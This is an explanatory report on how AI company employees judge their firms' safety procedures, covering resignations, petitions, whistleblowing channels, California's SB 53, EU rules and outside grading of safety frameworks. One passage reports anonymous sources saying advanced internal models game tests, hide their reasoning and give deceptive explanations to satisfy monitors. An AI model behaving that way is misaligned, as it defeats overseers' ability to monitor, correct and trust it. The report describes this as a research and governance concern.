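Statisticians have a partial solution called randomised response. Suppose a survey asks 200 employees, "Have you kept quiet about a safety concern?" Each first flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. If 130 people answer "yes", about 100 of those answers come from the coin. The other 30 come from the 100 or so people who answered honestly, so the estimate is 30%. Nobody who sees an individual "yes" can tell whether the coin dictated it. However, the margin of error roughly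 doubles, from about 6 percentage points to about 13, and a team of 20 people would learn almost nothing this way.

Even a perfectly anonymous survey can misrepresent employees' views if those who answer differ from those who don't. For example, 300 of a company's 1,000 employees (30%) might distrust its safety procedures. If 40% of the distrustful employees respond but only 10% of the others do, 120 of the 190 responses will be distrustful, or 63%. If fear or a sense of futility reverses those response rates, the figure will be 30 of 310, or 10%. A survey run by a whistleblower organisation may attract worried staff, while one run by management may attract contented ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by inviting a random sample and following up with people who don't reply, but they would need the company's cooperation to get a list of employees.

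Employees who own stock have a financial reason to sound confident. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, and an unfavorable survey could lower the value of those shares. According to AIWI, OpenAI once used exit agreements under which departing employees could lose vested equity if they criticized the company. Money may also affect what employees believe. Someone who expects to become rich if a launch goes well may sincerely find the test results more reassuring than a colleague with no shares would.

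Staff may also be more candid with one another than with researchers studying them. The Irish Times reports that after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The remark suggests that public statements can understate doubt inside a company. But group chats, like badly designed surveys, are unrepresentative, because people who feel comfortable with their company's safety work have less reason to join them.

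Finally, people who lose trust may leave. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, quit after concluding that the company's safety culture was broken, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Suppose that 100 of the 300 distrustful employees in the imaginary company resign and nobody replaces them. The next annual staff survey would show distrust falling from 30% to 22%, although nobody has changed their mind and the procedures are no better. To avoid mistaking this for progress, researchers would have to keep surveying people after they leave and report their answers alongside those of the colleagues who stayed.

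## What staff say in public and how they can report concerns

Researchers have barely surveyed AI company staff, so outsiders learn their views mainly from resignation posts, petitions and anonymous interviews, many of them from 2026. Most discuss the danger of AI in general, and only a few describe how a company's safety procedures work or fail. Employees can also raise concerns privately through a reporting channel, but companies publish almost nothing about what happens to those reports.

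### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on February 9, 2026, in what Business Today (2026) called a cryptic letter. He warned of several interconnected crises and wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", with constant pressure to set aside what matters most. A blog post by armageddonprose, *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns, Cites Existential Threat*, presents this as pressure to put competition before safety, but the quoted passage mentions neither. Sharma gave no example of a skipped test or a broken rule, so his letter is weak evidence about Anthropic's procedures, even though he ran one of the teams responsible for them.

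An OpenAI researcher left in the same week over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Two departures in a week are newsworthy, but companies with thousands of employees lose people every week for many reasons.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible. His post had more than 100 million views within days, but Fortune (2026) noted that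 more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

Coxon said much less about safety procedures. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process".

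His departure was a costly signal, meaning an action that someone insincere would probably find too expensive. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and could easily have waited if he had not believed his warning. He also still owned equity in OpenAI, which he had criticised too. He therefore likely meant what he said, but his financial sacrifice does not show how much he knew. After four months in pretraining, he may never have watched a weapons test or a release decision, and a tester who stays at the company and says nothing could know far more.

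Several people who kept their jobs agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only methods that can "nudge" AIs towards better behavior. Both comments are about whether the company's methods work well enough, and neither accused colleagues of ignoring a rule. Since both presumably had money and careers at stake, their candour is also evidence that they meant what they said, though weaker evidence than resigning would be.

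Marks also wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are. For now this is one manager's impression, but a staff survey could test it.

AI workers have urged executives to pause development, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. The report was based partly on interviews with a dozen employees at four companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress. These replies were about the pace of development, so an employee worried about a particular test or release rule would have learned little from them.

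### The July petition and the November interviews

In late July 2026, staff at several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the signatures that akrolsmir saved on July 28 lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

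The people who signed the petition should not be counted as dissenters. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The petition is about what competition might force every company to do, so an engineer could sign it while fully trusting the company's tests.

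The signers' 70 comments are more useful because a few touch on procedures. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous but had seen it put pressure on labs "to cut corners on safety". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that safety teams had to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google observed that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. That problem would remain even if staff followed every procedure, whereas Hadfield's worry is that they may not follow them properly.

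Of the 1,134 signers, 267 (24%) withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention online, but that is a surprisingly large share for a petition that Anthropic's chief executive had signed. Staff with a complaint their executives would dislike have a stronger reason to stay anonymous or silent.

Axios published the most detailed anonymous testimony on November 24, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says the sources were mainly concerned that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to game the tests, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. The most advanced internal systems reportedly gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. If this is right, a monitoring procedure that relies on reading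 a model's reasoning could miss the behavior it is meant to catch, even when staff follow it carefully.

Some sources believed the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the report contained no reply from executives to that charge. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had already delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. That delay is better evidence than either company's promise because Anthropic lost time by it.

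More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but readers cannot tell from them whether 5% or 50% of employees share these doubts, because reporters choose whom to call and worried people have more reason to answer. Readers also cannot tell whether a given source runs safety tests or only heard about them from colleagues. But anonymous sources can describe confidential results that a named employee could lose a job for revealing. The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies and that staff disagree about the remedy.

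### Trusting colleagues but not the rules

Hubinger's statement shows how someone can trust the people at a company more than its procedures. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the belief that Anthropic is trying its best concerns its benevolence and perhaps its integrity, while the belief that it has no adequate plan concerns its ability.

Staff may also trust their colleagues but doubt that those colleagues will be free to act well. Coxon thought his Anthropic colleagues understood the risks, but he expected competition to weaken the company's oversight. An engineer who has worked with a testing team for two years might trust it completely, but know that the chief executive can overrule it and launch anyway. The engineer then has interaction-based trust in the testers but little institution-based trust in the release rule.

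This kind of distrust can lead colleagues to rely on one another instead. The Irish Times describes the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, an effort to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Its members need to trust each other because they risk their jobs if one of them tells management.

Trust in colleagues is a fragile substitute for trust in rules, because colleagues leave. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's safeguards because Sharma led the research on them had to reconsider when Sharma left in February.

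### How a reporting channel works

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, is the fullest public description of a reporting channel at an AI company. An OpenAI engineer might use the channel to report, for example, that testers checked an early version of a model for weapons risks but not the version about to go on sale. AIWI's collection of cases includes a similar claim from April 2025, when anonymous insiders alleged that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released.

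The engineer can start by requesting a summary of the test results and of the recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lets employees request this summary, but OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details. If the summary does not resolve the concern, the engineer can make a report, which Compliance staff handle in one of two ways.

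| Step | Suspected misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Tell a manager, HR, Legal or Compliance, or use an anonymous line | Raise it in ordinary meetings first, or go to Compliance or the anonymous line at any time |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims to reply within two business days | No deadline |
| Who looks into it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance staff and subject experts |
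| What they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Possible result | Disciplinary action or changes to policies | No further action, or referral to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee |
| Feedback | An update within 30 days, except in unusual circumstances | A message when the review ends |
| Appeal | None described | None described |

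Intentionally breaking an AI safety policy counts as misconduct, so OpenAI investigates it through interviews and documents. But the reporting policy also lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", OpenAI's safety framework, as an example of an AI safety concern, and OpenAI says its review of such concerns is not a formal investigation. The engineer probably doesn't know whether the testers used the wrong version deliberately, yet that could determine how thoroughly anyone looks into it. In the framework, as quoted in 2025, OpenAI promised to "track and appropriately investigate" reports of noncompliance. OpenAI may regard an informal review as an appropriate investigation, but an employee could reasonably have expected more.

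OpenAI has a sensible argument for treating safety concerns differently. Many are disagreements among experts, such as whether a filter blocks enough dangerous requests, and an investigator looking for a guilty person would do little to help resolve them. The weakness is that the same informal process can also apply to a clear breach of the rules.

OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating them. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so an engineer who gets a poor review after complaining would have to show that the complaint was the reason. OpenAI may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after it closes an investigation into suspected retaliation or some other kinds of misconduct. It says it cannot use metadata from the anonymous reporting line to identify anyone, though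 the contents of a report could still reveal who made it.

An internal promise may also be hard to enforce. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that American technology companies usually employ people at will, and that standard contract terms can prevent an internal policy from creating legal rights. The US Supreme Court has also ruled that one major law, the Dodd-Frank Act, does not protect people who report inside their company but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator.

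AIWI found no appeal process at OpenAI for employees who disagree with the outcome, and no direct route to the board's safety committee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an escalation process for outside evaluators who work within a company. They would take a serious concern first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if the company did not resolve it, and in exceptional cases to the government. The same process could work for staff.

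The last resort is to go to an outside authority. OpenAI's policy allows employees to report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first, and it includes a link to the California attorney general's hotline. An employee who went to a newspaper would have much less protection under the policy, and OpenAI treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct.

Anthropic has a simpler channel for reporting breaches of its safety framework. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to the company's president. Both are powerful enough to fix a problem quickly, but they also have a large stake in the company's success. Anthropic has two other internal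 channels for safety concerns, one for emergencies involving harmful use of its services and one for suggesting improvements.

### What insiders say about these channels

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and found that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One insider quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* reported being poorly informed about the procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than outright dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers would automatically find out if an employee took part in training on how to report, which, if true, means that even learning about the channel could attract suspicion.

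These comments help explain why OpenAI's ban on subtle retaliation might not reassure people. An employee can prove they were dismissed but will struggle to prove they were passed over for promotion because they complained.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or what share distrusted their channel, and worried insiders may again have been the most likely to take part. The interviews therefore show some of the ways people lose trust in a channel, but not how often this happens.

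Employees may also judge a reporting channel by how their company treats leaks. One of AIWI's cases, from February 2026, involves reports that OpenAI's security staff built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out who could have seen information that later appeared in the press. Companies have legitimate reasons to look for leakers, and nothing in the case suggests that OpenAI used the tool on its anonymous reporting line. But an engineer who hears about it could easily hesitate before submitting a confidential complaint.

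AIWI's case collection covers six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies, and 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. All six named people tried internal channels first, and in every case the company eventually changed something. AIWI chose these cases from more than 70 using public sources, and a complaint that a company quietly ignored is unlikely to leave a public record, so the collection doesn't show that speaking up usually works.

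### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's past treatment of departing staff gives employees reason to distrust its reporting channel. Until 2024, employees who left without signing a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, putting about $2 million at risk, which AIWI says was 85% of his family's net worth.

In a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked for anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. After its exit agreements became public, OpenAI said it would release former staff from them. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the letter, credited the company for this but warned in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’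 of AI* that employees might still fear being fired and sued for damages.

A second dispute concerned reporting to regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* describes a letter to the SEC, reported in July 2024, in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower payments and could penalise those who took concerns to federal regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent disclosures to regulators. OpenAI published its first reporting policy that October.

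Both sides could be partly right. A company might not intend to stop anyone from calling a regulator, yet use contract wording that scares a cautious employee out of doing so. The effect on trust depends on what employees think the contract means, and few would want to risk their savings testing their interpretation in court.

AIWI cites an online post stating that more than 500 former employees had signed the exit agreements and only five had publicly confirmed their release. The second number is weak evidence of how many OpenAI released, since most people have no reason to announce it. OpenAI had opened its anonymous reporting line in April 2024, shortly before the dispute became public, so for a short time it was inviting current staff to speak up while its contracts discouraged former staff from doing so.

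### Which companies publish their policies, and how often staff use them

By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published their reporting policies, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not. Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its safety framework, and its policies on other misconduct were not public. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind gave no reason for keeping its policy private. Google DeepMind staff can use the channels in Google's public code of conduct, which bans retaliation. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that a company he did not name had sent AIWI a legal demand to stop campaigning for companies to publish their policies.

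OpenAI's whistleblower policy grew from three pages in 2024 to 13 in 2026. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations it had made for improving the first. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving those recommendations. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew suggested that the change could pressure other companies to follow.

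Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets employees and lawyers look for gaps in it, but does not show whether managers follow it. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many reports staff made, how many were anonymous, what the company did about them, and whether the people who made them still work there. No major AI company publishes these figures. Anthropic once informally gave METR, a group that evaluates AI models, some information on how staff used its reporting channel. By comparison, 54% of the about 70 Dutch firms in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing.

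Even if AI companies published these numbers, readers could easily misinterpret them. If a company received two reports last year, its staff might have had few concerns or might have been too afraid to raise them. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, in which companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines. This suggests that frequent reporting can be healthy, though well-managed companies may simply be more likely to welcome complaints and to avoid fines.

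Figures from outside AI help explain why experts advise caution. AIWI reports that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first raised their concern inside the company, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. But most people start internally, so most victims would be internal reporters even if internal and external reporting were equally safe.

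To account for this roughly, suppose that both percentages applied to the same 1,000 whistleblowers and that 100 of them suffered retaliation. Then 95 of the 750 who reported internally (about 13%) would have suffered it, compared with 5 of the other 250 (2%). On these assumptions, internal reporting would be about six times as risky. The percentages come from different groups of people, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller. An employer also cannot punish someone for a report to a regulator that it never hears about.

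### California's SB 53

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy might not be illegal. An employee who reported it might have no protection.

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, largely closed that gap for some employees when it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

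- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any major change with the reasons for it within 30 days
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months
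- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for Anthropic, which was reportedly aiming for a valuation of almost $2 trillion in September 2026, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

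The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many failures that would worry an engineer, such as testing the wrong version of a model, would not count.

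The law could still protect such an engineer. A large developer must now follow its published framework, so staff can report a breach of the framework as a breach of the law. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Companies may not punish staff for reporting or make them sign contracts that prevent it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

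These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A weapons tester clearly qualifies, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon may not. Transformer notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly. The law also protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not posts on social media or conversations with journalists, so it would not cover most of the testimony that reached the public in 2026.

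Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's written policy did not mention the monthly updates or quarterly reports, or set out a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all these things in practice, but employees deciding whether to trust the channel could not tell from the policy. More encouragingly, OpenAI does not restrict the anonymous channel to staff covered by SB 53.

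SB 53 makes it safer for staff to report that a company has broken a promise in its framework, but the company can still legally weaken the framework if it follows the new version and explains the change.

### Protection in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, passed in 2019, protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2, 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants, former employees and shareholders. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also go straight to a public authority, and in November 2025 the EU launched a secure online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

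Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. They qualify if they have already reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A researcher in Dublin who posted evidence of an illegal and immediately dangerous release might have a defence that a colleague in San Francisco would lack. A general fear that AI is moving too fast would not be enough for either of them.

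The United States had no equivalent federal law when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy in January 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a federal law would need to define risk carefully, because conventional rules might not cover someone warning about an unprecedented catastrophe.

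SB 53 may also produce the first regular figures on AI whistleblowing. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of reports from protected employees. The summary will not include complaints that companies settle internally.

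## Reviews of companies' published safety documents

Several groups of researchers now grade the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. They decide what a good framework should contain, collect a company's public statements and sometimes its answers to a questionnaire, score the company on each item, and combine the scores. Reviewers don't need the company's permission, but they usually have to rely on its own account of what it does.

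### Grading a framework line by line

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, graded 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

One of the frameworks was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The graders gave it 75% for external audits, because Anthropic had promised roughly annual outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether they worked. It got 25% for internal audits, because Anthropic mentioned internal compliance reviews but no audit department. The two criteria count equally, so the score for audits is 50%. Audits are one of six parts of risk governance:

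| Part of risk governance | Anthropic's score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 44% | 25% | 11.0 |
| Advice and challenge to management | 39% | 20% | 7.8 |
| Audits | 50% | 20% | 10.0 |
| Oversight by the board and others | 50% | 20% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 63% | 10% | 6.3 |
| Transparency | 72% | 5% | 3.6 |
| Total | | 100% | 48.7 |

The total rounds to 49%. Anthropic also scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them and 41% for treating them. The four areas count equally, so Anthropic's final score is their average, about 34%.

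Anthropic scored 34% on SaferAI's criteria, the highest of the 12 companies. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would still score only 54% overall. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard, so Anthropic's score doesn't mean that it does a third of what safety requires.

The ranking also depends on the weights. OpenAI came second with 33%, but it would lead by 33.0% to 32.3% if governance counted for 15% of the total and the other three areas shared the rest equally. A gap as large as the one between Anthropic and Cohere is much harder to attribute to the weights.

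The graders read only the frameworks, so some of the scores are odd. OpenAI got 25% for "speak-up culture" because its framework did not promise to protect staff from retaliation, although its separate reporting policy now does. xAI got 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers. The scores don't measure whether an engineer at either company would dare to complain.

SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed. It had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. Readers can look for favouritism because SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

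### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, including test results, news reports and research papers as well as company policies.

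The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey about matters they rarely disclose, such as their whistleblowing policies and their financial ties to outside testers. Five of the nine replied. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not reply.

Seven experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The experts could give more weight to the indicators they thought mattered most. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

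| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

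Anthropic's overall grade was a C+. Its best grade was a B+ for information sharing, and its worst was a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored higher than a D+ in that area. An outsider who saw only the overall grade would not know that Anthropic was rated higher for openness than for its plans.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also helps directly, because it gives the panel more evidence and is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with a policy position, even if its safety testing were excellent.

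Changes in grades since the December 2025 edition are hard to interpret. The institute kept 35 of the indicators and almost the whole panel, which makes the editions easier to compare. But it added one indicator for serious incidents and another for military use, and both could lower a company's grade even if its safety procedures had not changed. xAI's fall from a D to an F may partly reflect reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. The drop in OpenAI's grade is even less certain, because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the report's text lists the grade as a C+.

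The index can sometimes compare a company's policy with its record, which SaferAI's method cannot. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Such comparisons still depend on someone outside the company finding out what it did. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

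Google DeepMind ranks well above Meta in the index, but SaferAI gave Meta 21% and DeepMind 20%. DeepMind gets credit in the index for its research and testing, while SaferAI counted only the promises in each company's framework, and Meta's were more explicit about how disasters might happen. Someone deciding which company to trust would need to know what each grade measures.

### Promises to the White House

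In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point only if its own public documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

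The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed the commitments only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Wang and colleagues point out that companies may have good reasons not to disclose their security measures, and that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Some of the 11 companies also build few models of their own. The study is therefore better evidence that nobody could check the promises than that companies broke them.

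Vague wording also made it harder to check whether companies had kept their commitments. For example, companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean giving those teams a veto over launches or just a bigger budget. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

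No single document has replaced the 2023 commitments, which were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. This promise was specific enough to check, and SaferAI found that six signatories, including Mistral, had not published one. California, New York and the European Union have since made frameworks part of their AI rules. In September 2026, AI companies also signed a new set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump.

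### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

A single grade is weak evidence of whether a company will keep its promises in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good case to study because the company has kept past versions online since 2023 and logs the changes. The table lists the main changes up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Dropped or weakened | Added |
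|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every three months (now six); tests fixed in advance | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; internal reports on dangers and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A promise to define tests for the next safety level ahead of time | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders | |
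| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did | Regular risk reports; a public safety roadmap; outside review in some cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | A power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, to request outside reviews |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Access to completely unredacted risk reports for all staff with regular clearance (now at least 200 employees) | A duty to disclose every redaction in public reports |

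Some of Anthropic's early changes look convenient. It doubled the interval between evaluations in the same update where it admitted finishing one round three days late. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also narrowed its protection against insiders in the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, arguing that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. Both explanations are plausible, but an outsider can't tell from the documents whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusions if the old rules had been easy to meet.

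Version 3.0 went much further. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic had originally said its rules would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

Anthropic gave other reasons for the change besides competition from less careful companies. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the tests proved too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial left the question open. Governments were also moving slowly. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build, since researchers at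 RAND had concluded that the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that their safety measures work. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless company, which is when outsiders would most want a delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that others are taking similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must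 both approve the risk report.

The definition of "highly capable" also determines when outside review is compulsory. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a dramatic boost to research from AI would not cross the threshold if other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement and has been hard to define. But a reader who checks only whether Anthropic has promised an outside review could easily miss that the condition for it has changed.

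Critics disagree about how far the new version still binds Anthropic. Zvi calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfill, but fears others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

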